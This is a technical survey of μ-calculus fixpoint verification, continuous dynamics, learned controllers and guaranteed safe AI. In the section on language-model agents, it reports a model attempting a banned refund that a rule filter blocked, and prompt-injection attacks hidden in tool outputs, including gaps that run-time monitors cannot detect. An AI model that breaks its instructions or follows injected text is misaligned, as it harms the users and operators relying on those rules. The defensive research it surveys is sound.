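The variable z is 1 when another round is due. Angel can end the game only by reaching x = 0, because each subtraction sets z back to 1. Starting from x = −1, she would have to play forever, which counts as a loss. In formulas with several fixpoints, each fixpoint gets its own variable. The method needs two different values, so structures with a single element have a separate translation.

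The translations between the two logics also preserve provability, and translating a formula into the other logic and back gives a provably equivalent formula. So if one proof system is complete, the other is too. Two fixpoint variables are therefore enough to express every property in the first-order μ-calculus.

Despite these results, translating a proof with sabotage moves into a proof in the propositional μ-calculus can lengthen it by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. The first-order translation from games to fixpoints builds on the propositional one.

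### A differential equation as a fixpoint

Abou El Wafa and Platzer also describe continuous motion by a greatest fixpoint. If a motion leads from state p to state q in time t, there is a state u such that the motion leads from p to u in time t/2 and from u to q in time t/2. We can halve each part again, and so on.

The halving condition alone is not enough, because a relation that connects all states also satisfies it. Each part must therefore also pass a local test. If a part leads from p to q in time t, then q must lie within kt²/2 of p + t · F(p), where F(p) is the rate of change at p and k bounds how fast that rate changes. The set of triples (p, q, t) that pass the test at every level of halving is the greatest fixpoint. Abou El Wafa and Platzer prove that, for a closed region with suitable bounds on the motion, these are exactly the triples in which the motion leads from p to q in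 time t.

The braking vehicle shows why this works. It starts at position 0 with speed 20 and reaches position 30 after two seconds of braking. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose we know its speed at each moment and want only its position.

| Length of each part | Positions that pass the test after 2 s |
| --- | --- |
| 2 s | 30 to 50 |
| 1 s | 30 to 40 |
| 0.5 s | 30 to 35 |
| 0.25 s | 30 to 32.5 |

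Each halving divides the error of a part by four but doubles the number of parts, so the total error halves. In general, the number of rounds that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the length of the motion and to the logarithm of the accuracy.

The same description can be read as a game between two players, Angel and Demon. Angel picks a halfway state, and Demon chooses which half Angel must defend next. Angel wins if every part passes the local test, however long Demon continues.

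Differential equations therefore add no expressive power to the first-order μ-calculus over the real numbers. A fixpoint can replace each equation, and the proof system can prove that the replacement is correct.

### Robust properties

A finite number of halvings turns a claim about motion into a statement of real arithmetic, which contains only sums, products, comparisons and quantifiers over real numbers. Tarski proved that a program can decide any such statement. But a finite approximation always has some error, so it may not settle a claim that depends on exact boundary values.

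Suppose x starts anywhere from 1 to 2 and falls at rate 1 for at most one second, within a region large enough not to restrict its motion. The lowest value x can reach is 0.

| Safety claim | Is it true? | Is it true if the boundary counts as safe? | Robust? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x > −0.01 | yes | yes | yes |
| x > 0 | no | yes | no |
| x > 0.01 | no | no | yes |

A safety claim is robust if adding the boundary to the safe region cannot turn the claim from false to true. The definition requires a bounded time, a closed and bounded set of starting states, and a closed and bounded region for the motion. The safe region must exclude its boundary. For the braking vehicle, the claim x < m is not robust when v² = 2A(m − x), because the vehicle stops exactly at m and the claim fails only there. The claim x < m + 0.01 is robust.

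Abou El Wafa and Platzer prove that a program can decide every robust claim by searching for proofs of the claim and its negation at the same time. If the claim is true, the motion stays some positive distance from the boundary, and a fine enough approximation has an error smaller than that distance. If it is false, some run leaves the safe region by a positive distance, and a fine enough approximation detects this. A similar result holds for claims that a motion reaches a goal. The program does not need the distance as an input, whereas earlier definitions of robustness usually required a fixed margin.

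A claim that is not robust may still be easy to settle in another way. The exact solution shows that x > 0 is false in the table. For the braking vehicle, the invariant proves x ≤ m even when the vehicle stops exactly at m. The theorem does not cover this claim because the claim's safe region includes the boundary.

### Games with rational choices

Platzer showed that differential game logic can express more than differential dynamic logic, which has no opponent. Abou El Wafa and Platzer found that this extra power depends on letting players choose any real number inside a loop. If they may choose only rational values and durations there, the two logics express the same properties.

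Because there are only countably many rational numbers, the players can reach only countably many states from any starting state, and a single real number can encode an infinite list of these states. A fixpoint formula such as νX.φ can therefore be written as "there is a list that contains the current state, and φ holds at every state on the list when X stands for the list". This is the Knaster–Tarski formula with an ordinary quantifier over numbers in place of the fixpoint. Nested loops also become unnecessary.

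The restriction to rational times changes some games. If x starts at 0 and rises at rate 1, a player who wants to stop when x² = 2 has to wait √2 seconds, which is irrational. Abou El Wafa and Platzer consider the restriction harmless in practice because few properties of interest hold only at irrational times.

### Consequences for KeYmaera X

The theorem on robust claims covers a single continuous motion over a bounded time. But a controller repeats its decisions in a loop, and no program can decide all safety claims about such loops. According to Fulton and Platzer, people therefore construct proofs in KeYmaera X partly by hand and partly with heuristics. Quesel and colleagues reported that the older KeYmaera's automatic prover took impractically long on some complex properties.

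Abou El Wafa and Platzer suggest three uses for their results. KeYmaera X could automatically prove robust claims about the continuous parts of a model. The finite approximations could supply invariants for these parts, and some approximation is certain to yield one for any true claim that meets the conditions above. A translation between games and fixpoints could also connect KeYmaera X to model checkers for the μ-calculus. The 2025 paper does not report an implementation of these uses.

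It also gives no bound on the running time of the proof search. Its bounds count rounds of halving, and each round can double the number of parts. For the vehicle that brakes from 20 metres per second to a stop in four seconds, the general bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.01 after 22 rounds, with about two million parts. For one minute of motion under the same equations, it requires 142 rounds and more than 10^42 parts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the program must then decide a statement of real arithmetic about all the intermediate states, and standard methods can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. The game version avoids writing out every part, but its quantifiers alternate in each round, which also takes a lot of computation. For the braking vehicle, one line of differentiation shows that v² ≤ 2A(m − x) is an invariant.

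## Verifying autonomous systems with learned components

In many newer systems a neural network chooses the actions. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outcomes, so nobody writes down when it will brake or turn back. A proof about such a system may then cover:

- the set of actions that the system may take, whatever chooses among them
- the program that makes the high-level decisions
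- the network itself, with its particular weights

The robot's table of actions specifies when "out", "home" and charge(n) are allowed, but not which of them the robot will choose.

### What every policy inherits

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be a neural network, and it may remember earlier states or choose at random. If it chooses only among the allowed actions, it can remove transitions from the robot's system but cannot add any. Box formulas that held for the original system therefore still hold, but a diamond formula may fail because the policy has removed the transition that made it true.

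Two example policies start from (0, 0). The first performs charge(2), moves to (1, 1) and never moves again. The second performs charge(1) forever.

| Property | Robot without a policy | Refuses to move at (1, 1) | Recharges for ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot is never stranded | true | true | true |
| Docking is always inevitable | true | false | true |
| Distance 1 can be reached | true | true | false |

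The formula for inevitable docking contains ⟨−⟩true, which is false where the first policy stops. That policy still preserves every property of the form "the robot never enters a state where p holds".

The general result uses simulation between a state s of the robot and a state t of the robot under the policy, where t includes the policy's memory. State s simulates t if both have the same labels and data and, for every a-transition from t to a state t′, s has an a-transition to a state that simulates t′. If s simulates t, then t satisfies every formula without diamonds that s satisfies, provided the formula negates only basic facts.

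The proof is by induction on the formula. Suppose s simulates t, s satisfies [a]φ, and t moves to t′ by a. Then s has a matching move to a state s′ that satisfies φ, so t′ satisfies φ by the induction hypothesis. For a fixpoint, we compare the two constructions stage by stage, starting both from the empty set for μ or from all states for ν. If every state simulated by a member of one stage is in the corresponding stage of the other construction, the same is true at the next stage, and unions and intersections preserve this at the limits. Quantifiers over data work in the same way.

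In *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) state a real-time version for a branching-time logic whose formulas quantify only over all paths. They consider only paths on which the system never gets stuck, and this assumption replaces the diamond in "inevitable". For our robot, this means the policy must choose some action whenever one is possible. Docking also remains inevitable under every such policy, because each move away from the dock uses charge. The policy that recharges forever meets the condition too, but it never reaches distance 1.

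Whether a policy inherits a property can depend on how the property is worded. In the process version of the logic, "never stranded" meant that some action is always possible, which requires diamond modalities. The policy that stops at (1, 1) violates that formula even though the battery isn't empty.

### Enforcing the allowed set

Training does not guarantee that a network's actions stay within the allowed set, so designers put a filter between the network and the motors. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm for this, Justified Speculative Control, starts from a safety proof in differential dynamic logic. KeYmaera X turns the verified model into two tests that run alongside the learner. The first checks whether the proof allows a proposed action, and the second checks whether the last observed change matches the model's differential equations.

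While observations match the model, a filter restricts the learner to actions proven safe, and a theorem guarantees that the learner never violates the safety condition, either during training or with the finished policy. If observations stop matching the model, the filter allows any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. A refined version then rewards the learner for bringing the system back into line with the model. In experiments, this quickly returned the system to known safe states, though it is not guaranteed to do so.

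A filter also needs at least one allowed action in every reachable state. For the robot, b ≥ d ensures this, since "home" is possible whenever d ≥ 1. The claim that an allowed action always exists contains a diamond modality, so it needs its own proof.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that read a customer's order or issue a refund. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, concludes that static verification is currently impractical for whole pipelines that contain a large language model, and recommends run-time checks as a complement. These checks again enforce an allowed set, which now depends on the calls the agent has already made.

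An example is the rule that an agent may read an order only after the order's owner has logged in. In the first-order μ-calculus it would be

∀o.νX.([read(o)]false ∧ [−login(owner(o))]X)

where the second box covers every action except that login. The formula has no diamonds, so every agent behind a filter that enforces it inherits it. The existing tools use simpler logics over finite records of calls. *VIGIL* (2026) gives the reason: on a finite record, a safety rule unfolds into a formula without quantifiers, which a constraint solver can decide, whereas a solver cannot directly handle arbitrary temporal logic over infinite paths.

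*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules translate into first-order logic without fixpoints. Before each tool call, a solver checks whether the record of the run so far, with that call added, could still be part of a complete run that obeys the rules. If not, the model has to generate another call. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions explicitly banned it, and Agent-C blocked the attempt.

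On simulated customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, but only to 75.2% and 70.6%. The filter guarantees only that a call doesn't break a rule, so the agent can still fail to complete its task.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use linear temporal logic on finite traces. Their system, ContrAgent, evaluates each basic condition on the current call, for instance whether a refund is at most $42, and passes the truth values to a finite automaton. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven customer-service domains:

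| Method | Permitted tasks completed (%) | Forbidden tasks blocked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no rules | 91 | 32 |
| rules in the model's instructions | 64 | 94 |
| a second language model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

With a weaker model, rules in the instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested their rules on 5,435 recorded runs in which an agent had broken a procedure. The rules caught 75.1% of these runs. With perfect information about whether the key action had succeeded, they still caught only 75.4%, so almost all the misses came from requirements that no rule covered.

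In another test, attackers hid instructions in emails and other tool outputs. The rules cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% diverted the agent or changed its written reply without causing a harmful tool call, which a filter on tool calls cannot detect. The others led the agent to make calls whose arguments were all legitimate. Rules derived from the recorded attacks lowered the rate to 1.7%, but this was measured on those same attacks.

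Liveness rules are harder to enforce. An agent can't break the rule "After every refund, the agent eventually sends a confirmation" while the session is running, because it could still send the confirmation later. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if it still doesn't comply. Agent-C also lets a session end in an error state when required calls haven't been made. If the rule instead requires the confirmation to be the agent's next action, it is a safety property, and ContrAgent can enforce it by rejecting any other action.

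### Checking the decision-making program

One can also verify the program that chooses actions instead of filtering the actions themselves. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) note that many autonomous systems have layers. In an unmanned aircraft, an agent picks the destination and an autopilot flies there. The agent rarely uses exact sensor values. It receives alerts, such as when a quantity passes a threshold, and chooses among a limited number of plans. A model checker can therefore explore its decisions even though the aircraft moves continuously.

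Their agents are programs in a language called Gwendolen, with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The model checker, AJPF, runs the agent program directly, so nobody has to build a separate model. Wherever outside information could arrive, AJPF explores both the case where it does and the case where it doesn't, so the result holds however the environment behaves. The specification language is propositional linear temporal logic with extra operators for what the agent believes, intends and does. It is weaker than the μ-calculus. The extra operators depend only on the program's current state, so we could treat them as labels and translate the rest into the μ-calculus.

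One example is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. Fisher and colleagues proved that whenever it believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may be wrong, because a survivor can lie hidden under rubble. If we also assume that its sensors detect every survivor, we can deduce, outside the model checker, that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty.

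Verification also cannot prove that a satellite always stays on its path, since a leaking fuel line may push it off. It can prove that if the satellite detects that it has left its path, it forms the intention to return. One failed verification exposed a bug in which the satellite could try to go to two places at once if it received a message to move elsewhere while it was recovering.

They consider an agent correct if it never chooses an option that it believes will lead to something bad. They compare this to how we judge people, who act safely if they make the safest choice they can with the information they have. This standard is reasonable for assigning blame, but it doesn't measure how often the agent's beliefs are true, which a passenger would also want to know.

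Later work divided the verification in the same way. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) checked the agent program of a vehicle in a convoy with AJPF and used a model checker for timed automata to study the convoy's timing. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) turned the assumptions about the environment into monitors that report violations.

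The method requires an agent whose beliefs and plans a program can read. A neural network used as the agent has no list of beliefs to read.

### Proving properties of the network

Verifying a network that controls a vehicle requires analysing the two together. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses a type of network that a designer can convert exactly into a logic circuit. The network divides the state space into finitely many boxes and picks one action for each. Starting from the possible initial states, the verifier computes for each step a set of boxes that contain every state the vehicle could reach, including the states between two decisions. If the boxes for step k + 1 lie inside those for step k, and no box so far touches an unsafe state, the vehicle will never reach an unsafe state. The boxes for step k are then an invariant,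 like b ≥ d for the robot.

If a box touches an unsafe state, forbidding the action that led there may come too late. Suppose our robot's "out" required only b ≥ 1, and a network took the robot from (0, 3) out to (1, 2), out to (2, 1) and then home to (1, 0), where it is stranded. The mistake was going out at (1, 2), since once the robot was at (2, 1), going further out would have been no better than heading home.

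The repair method, ReachECO, therefore searches backwards. Starting from a box of states that fails, it looks for an action after which every possible next box again has a safe action, and so on for h steps. If there is none, it moves one step back in time and increases h by one. Each round combines a diamond modality for the controller's choice with a box modality for everything that might happen next. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure terminates and never certifies an unsafe controller. They used it to repair controllers for cruise control, docking and driving. A controller that fails certification may still be safe, because the boxes of states also contain states that the vehicle can't reach.

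One can train a second network to predict an invariant instead of computing it. A control barrier function B assigns a number to every state. The states with B ≥ 0 must all be safe, and in each of them some control input must keep B from falling too fast, so that B never drops below zero. For the robot, B = b − d would work. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that a learned certificate is no more guaranteed to be correct than a learned controller, so a verifier has to check it separately.

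In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into small simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and use linear functions to bound the network and its rates of change on each one. If the bounds neither prove nor refute the condition, the program splits the simplex in two and checks each half. The table gives their results on six problems, alongside those of the constraint solver dReal where they report a comparison.

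| Layer sizes | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not available |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not available |

One of the small networks took 36 minutes, longer than the largest network, because the program had to examine three million regions. All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, though the computer was also modest, with 6 GB of memory on its graphics card.

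These proofs show that a safe input exists in every state with B ≥ 0, but not that a neural controller will choose it, so the system still needs a filter that enforces the certificate's condition.

Proving liveness requires something like a ranking function. A decreasing quantity isn't enough when its values are real numbers, because it can fall from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on without reaching its target. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses a quadratic function V of a spacecraft's position and velocity, four numbers in all. The bound on V shrinks by a fixed factor ρ < 1 at each step, so after n steps V is at most ρⁿ times its starting bound. If ρ were 0.9 and V had to fall from 100 to 0.01, for example, 88 steps would be enough. The number of steps left is a whole number, so it can serve as the ranking.

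A program uses this function to generate proofs, written in the proof-checking language Lean, that the spacecraft docks within N steps and stays docked. This certificate is a formula, not a network. The model also doesn't limit thrust, so a real spacecraft with weaker engines might miss the deadline or fail to dock.

### Motion planning from μ-calculus formulas

None of the work on networks above states its goals in a temporal logic. Robot motion planning, on the other hand, has used the μ-calculus itself. In *Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Deterministic μ-Calculus Specifications*, Karaman and Frazzoli (2009) build a graph of positions that a vehicle can reach, adding random samples as they go, and test the growing graph with a local model checker. Their fragment of the logic has no boxes, and "and" may only join a formula to a basic fact or its negation. A formula then describes a single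 path, such as one that visits a charging station infinitely often:

νX.μY.((station ∧ ⟨−⟩X) ∨ ⟨−⟩Y)

This suits random sampling because new samples only add transitions, and by the dual of the preservation result, adding transitions cannot make a true formula without boxes false. The planner can stop as soon as the formula holds, and the path that makes it true is the plan. While the formula is false, more samples may still produce a plan.

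Bárcenas, Benítez-Guerrero and colleagues (2017), in *Branching Path Planning with Modal Logics*, use the alternation-free μ-calculus on finite maps to plan for several robots at once. The formula

μX.(p ∨ ⟨−⟩X) ∧ μX.(q ∨ ⟨−⟩X)

means that p can be reached and q can be reached, possibly along different routes. Their planner extracts a tree from a sequent proof of the formula, and each robot follows one branch. They prove that it finds a plan exactly when one exists. They also state that tree-shaped plans rule out collisions, but their definition allows two branches to pass through the same place, so robots that arrive there together could still collide.

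### Is there a pedestrian ahead?

All these methods take some basic facts as given. When the facts are measurements, a proof can allow for errors. If the robot's battery gauge may read up to one unit too high, requiring a reading of at least d + 3 before the robot goes out guarantees b ≥ d + 2. But "a pedestrian is ahead" is either true or false, and nobody has a formula over camera pixels that defines it.

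Let p mean that a pedestrian is ahead and q that the car's detector reports one. A verifier may well be able to prove that the car brakes whenever q holds. We want to know that it brakes whenever p holds, and the following sequent connects the two:

always (p → q), always (q → brake) ⊢ always (p → brake)

The sequent is valid and easy to prove, but the rules of the μ-calculus can't establish its first assumption. They only derive formulas from other formulas, and whether p holds in a state is part of the system's description, which someone has to get right.

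The same gap appears in one of the aviation rules that Fisher and colleagues verified. When two aircraft approach head-on, each must turn right. They verified that if the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes that its own direction is to the right. This formula remains true if the sensors miss the other aircraft and the two collide.

Testing can estimate how often a detector fails, but a low failure rate is not enough to prove that a failure never happens. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the misses are independent. Over 1,000 encounters, the chance of at least one miss is about 10%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because fog or an unusual costume can make a detector fail for as long as the fog or costume is in view. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms. With enough false alarms, the car would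 satisfy its safety property but never reach its destination.

Run-time monitors don't close the gap. A test like the one in Justified Speculative Control compares sensor readings with the model's predictions. If the camera misses a pedestrian, both show an empty road, so the test passes. Language-model agents have a similar problem with text. ContrAgent treats an address as suspicious if it came from a tool's output and the user never mentioned it. But the check matches the text of the address, so it can miss an address that the model has rewritten.

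Verifiers can prove narrower facts about a detector, for example that changing any of a given photograph's pixels by less than a certain amount will not make the detector miss the pedestrian in it. Such a proof covers only images close to that photograph, and a person must first confirm that the photograph shows a pedestrian.

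## Fixpoint verification in guaranteed safe AI

A proof that a car brakes whenever its detector reports a pedestrian is only useful if the detector matches the street. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose making such assumptions an explicit part of every safety claim. They define guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world.
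- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

They argue that testing alone cannot give such assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. In the proposal, the verifier examines what the system does or outputs, so no one has to understand how the AI works inside.

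### The components as fixpoint objects

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A policy chooses each action from the history so far. The specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates this number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

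If we keep only which outcomes are possible and ignore how likely they are, each component has a counterpart in the μ-calculus:

| Component | Counterpart | For the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| world model, with the policy | transition system | the table of actions, with a rule for choosing among them |
| safety specification | fixpoint formula | νX.(¬stranded ∧ [−]X) |
| verifier | checker for sequent proofs | a program that checks the five sequents for b ≥ d |

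Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read. They consider at least level 8 necessary for strong guarantees. The robot's five-line proof would be at level 10, and a long machine-made proof would be at level 9, which they consider sufficient because a few hundred lines of code can check such a proof.

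Some specifications do not fit the table directly. One example is a limit on the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. This specification compares two courses of events, while a μ-calculus formula describes the possible futures of one state. To express the comparison, one could build a transition system that runs both courses of events side by side under the same conditions.

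Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL, a relative of CTL that replaces "on every path" and "on some path" with bounds on probability. They do not ask for the μ-calculus, and neither does the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme based on the same ideas. The programme's first plan, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists many kinds of certificate, including proofs by induction over a well-founded order. The revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes specifications as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries. None of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page has "μ-calculus" in its title. The closest are "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic" and "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML", both of which ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed as active in September 2026.

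### The argument for safety

Whatever the logic, the argument that a deployed system is safe has four premises:

1. The world model covers everything the system can cause that matters to the specification.
2. The specification rules out the harms that matter.
3. The proof that the model satisfies the specification is correct.
4. The deployed system behaves as modelled.

If all four are true, the system does not cause those harms. A proof checker tests only the third. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore judges formal evidence partly by how well the verified model matches the implemented system and by whether its assumptions can be traced.

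### Does the world model cover enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to overapproximate reality where feasible, meaning that it allows at least everything that can really happen. The model then simulates the world, so any formula without diamonds that holds in the model also holds in the world, just as such formulas carry over from the robot to its policies. Claims that something stays possible may not carry over. For example, νX.(⟨off⟩true ∧ [−]X) expresses that a person can always switch the system off, and it may hold in the model but fail in the world because the model contains an off-transition that the world lacks.

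The strongest objection to this premise is that people are hard to model. A model for a household robot or a chatbot has to allow for whatever its users might do. If the model is too narrow, it leaves out things that will happen. If it allows every reaction, even a harmless sentence may lead someone in the model to commit violence, and no useful safety claim can be proved. Critics doubt that anyone can find a workable model between these extremes, especially for an AI that is good at manipulating people.

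Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and can treat human behaviour as nondeterministic instead of predicting it. This answers the charge of false precision, but the model may still be too loose to prove anything. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a plan only needs a model that is right about one course of events, so an AI could have such a model without anyone having one that includes every harmful course of events, which a safety proof needs.

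They add that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can dispute an assumption that is written down, although writing it down does not make it more likely to be true.

They give a simple way to include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved for those steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = one in a million and one step per second, this gives:

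| Running time | Steps | Probability is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| 1 week | 604,800 | 54.6% |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7.5% |

One remedy proposed for guaranteed safe AI is to verify the system for a limited period, and to shut it down or move it to a safe mode if verification for the next period fails. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but 24 separately verified hours still guarantee only a 91.7% probability of safety over the day, unless new observations reduce ε.

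Another remedy is a run-time monitor that checks whether observations fit the model and switches to a trusted backup controller if they do not. Some critics see this as an admission that safety is not guaranteed, but defenders reply that the guarantee was always conditional on the model and that the monitor checks this condition. How well it can do so depends on the quality of its sensors.

### Does the specification rule out the right harms?

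The specification "never harm a person" needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Researchers have proposed definitions, but people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can use a substitute that is easier to measure, but it may stop matching harm once an AI optimises against it, even if it matches in ordinary situations. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may therefore have to be very accurate, especially for an AI that is good at planning.

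Part of their answer is to start with narrower specifications. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In the first-order μ-calculus, this could be

νX.(∀s.(Listed(s) → [make(s)]false) ∧ [−]X)

The formula means that the machine never makes a sequence on the list. It does not exclude an unlisted dangerous sequence, or two permitted fragments that a customer joins later. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Addressing the specification's weakness this way would require a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

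The same happens when one specifies the whole system instead of its parts. "The car never collides" may be a usable specification even though the detector has no usable specification of its own, but proving it requires a model of how camera images relate to the street.

A more general objection is that supporters use closed, well-understood tasks to argue that the proposal is feasible, but general-purpose AI to argue that it is important. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that partial successes, such as secure software and tamper-proof sensors, are useful in themselves, and that guarantees should be used alongside testing and other methods. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not show that a general-purpose assistant could ever have a comparable guarantee.

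### Is the proof correct, and does the real system match it?

The third premise is the easiest to establish, because a small program can check the proof, provided that the proof rules, such as the discharge condition for loops, are sound. Until recently, the main objection was that proving even simple properties of ordinary software took specialists a lot of work.

The fourth premise can fail because of the hardware. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have compromised formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. They propose verifying the hardware too, starting with simple sensors, memory and processors whose proofs are based on physics. The chip's behaviour then becomes part of the world model, so the first premise has to cover it.

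A neural controller adds another possible mismatch, because the program that runs may not compute the same function as the network that the verifier examined. Dalrymple's 2024 plan included a compiler to ensure that the two match, but only as a stretch goal.

Evidence from conventional software suggests that the match can be close. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (a small operating-system core) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

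### From yes or no to probabilities

A μ-calculus formula is either true or false in a state, but guaranteed safe AI usually requires a bound on the probability of harm. The difference matters when harm is possible but very unlikely.

Suppose a solar-powered robot's charge b rises by 1 each hour with probability 2/3 and falls by 1 with probability 1/3. At b = 0 the robot is permanently stranded. A robot that starts at b = 20 could lose charge 20 hours in a row, so "never stranded" is false, but the probability that it is ever stranded is less than one in a million.

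Quantitative μ-calculi, which Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan among others developed, can express this. Each transition leads to a probability distribution over states, and each formula has a value from 0 to 1:

| Formula | Value in a state |
| --- | --- |
| p | 1 if p holds, otherwise 0 |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| ⟨a⟩φ | the largest expected value of φ after any a-transition |
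| [a]φ | the smallest expected value of φ after any a-transition |
| μX.φ, νX.φ | the least and greatest fixpoints among functions from states to [0, 1] |

If a state has several a-transitions, the choice among them has no known probability. This matches the proposal's world model, which returns a set of distributions.

The formula μX.(stranded ∨ ⟨−⟩X) now gives the highest possible probability of ever being stranded. Stage k + 1 of its construction gives the probability of being stranded within k hours. We can again use the Knaster–Tarski theorem to bound the fixpoint from above. If F is the formula's operator and F(f) ≤ f in every state, then the least fixpoint is at most f.

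Let f(b) = (1/2)^b. At b = 0 this is 1, as required. For b ≥ 1, the expected value of f after one hour is

2/3 · (1/2)^(b+1) + 1/3 · (1/2)^(b−1) = (1/3 + 2/3) · (1/2)^b = (1/2)^b

So F(f) ≤ f, and starting from b = 20, the probability of ever being stranded is at most (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Checking the inequality takes one line of arithmetic and bounds this probability for infinitely many states and an unlimited running time.

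The function f serves as an invariant. It is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises, and both of ARIA's plans list certificates of this kind. As with b ≥ d, a person or a solver still has to find f.

The simplest quantitative μ-calculi have two drawbacks for this purpose:

- The value of "φ and ψ" is not the probability that both happen. Before a fair coin toss, ⟨toss⟩heads and ⟨toss⟩tails both have the value 1/2. Their conjunction also has the value 1/2, although the coin cannot show both sides. In the game reading, Adam picks one of the two claims before the toss.
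- A formula has a probability as its value, but it cannot state that this probability is below some limit and then use that statement inside a larger formula. PCTL can.

Matteo Mio and Alex Simpson addressed the second problem with a form of addition that stops at 1, written φ ⊕ ψ. The formula μX.(φ ⊕ X) has value 0 if φ does. Otherwise each stage adds the value of φ again until the total reaches 1, so the formula tests whether a probability is above 0. A matching form of subtraction handles other thresholds, and the resulting logic can express PCTL. Mio and Simpson also gave automatic methods for finite systems, but described them as impractical.

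### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would let another AI act only within agreed specifications. ARIA hoped to demonstrate this in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. It also hoped that success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such safeguards. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications.

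The plan has since changed a great deal:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | ARIA drops the £18 million machine-learning part and expands the work on tools |
| May 2026 | a revised plan makes cybersecurity the first application |
| by late November 2026 | ARIA funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million |
| end of 2027 | the programme is due to finish |

The machine-learning team was supposed to train models to write world models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so models would probably gain many of these abilities without the programme's help.

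The applications changed for a related reason. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview, the original approach depended on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and events had ruled this out. ARIA cancelled a second round of projects that would have controlled physical systems, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

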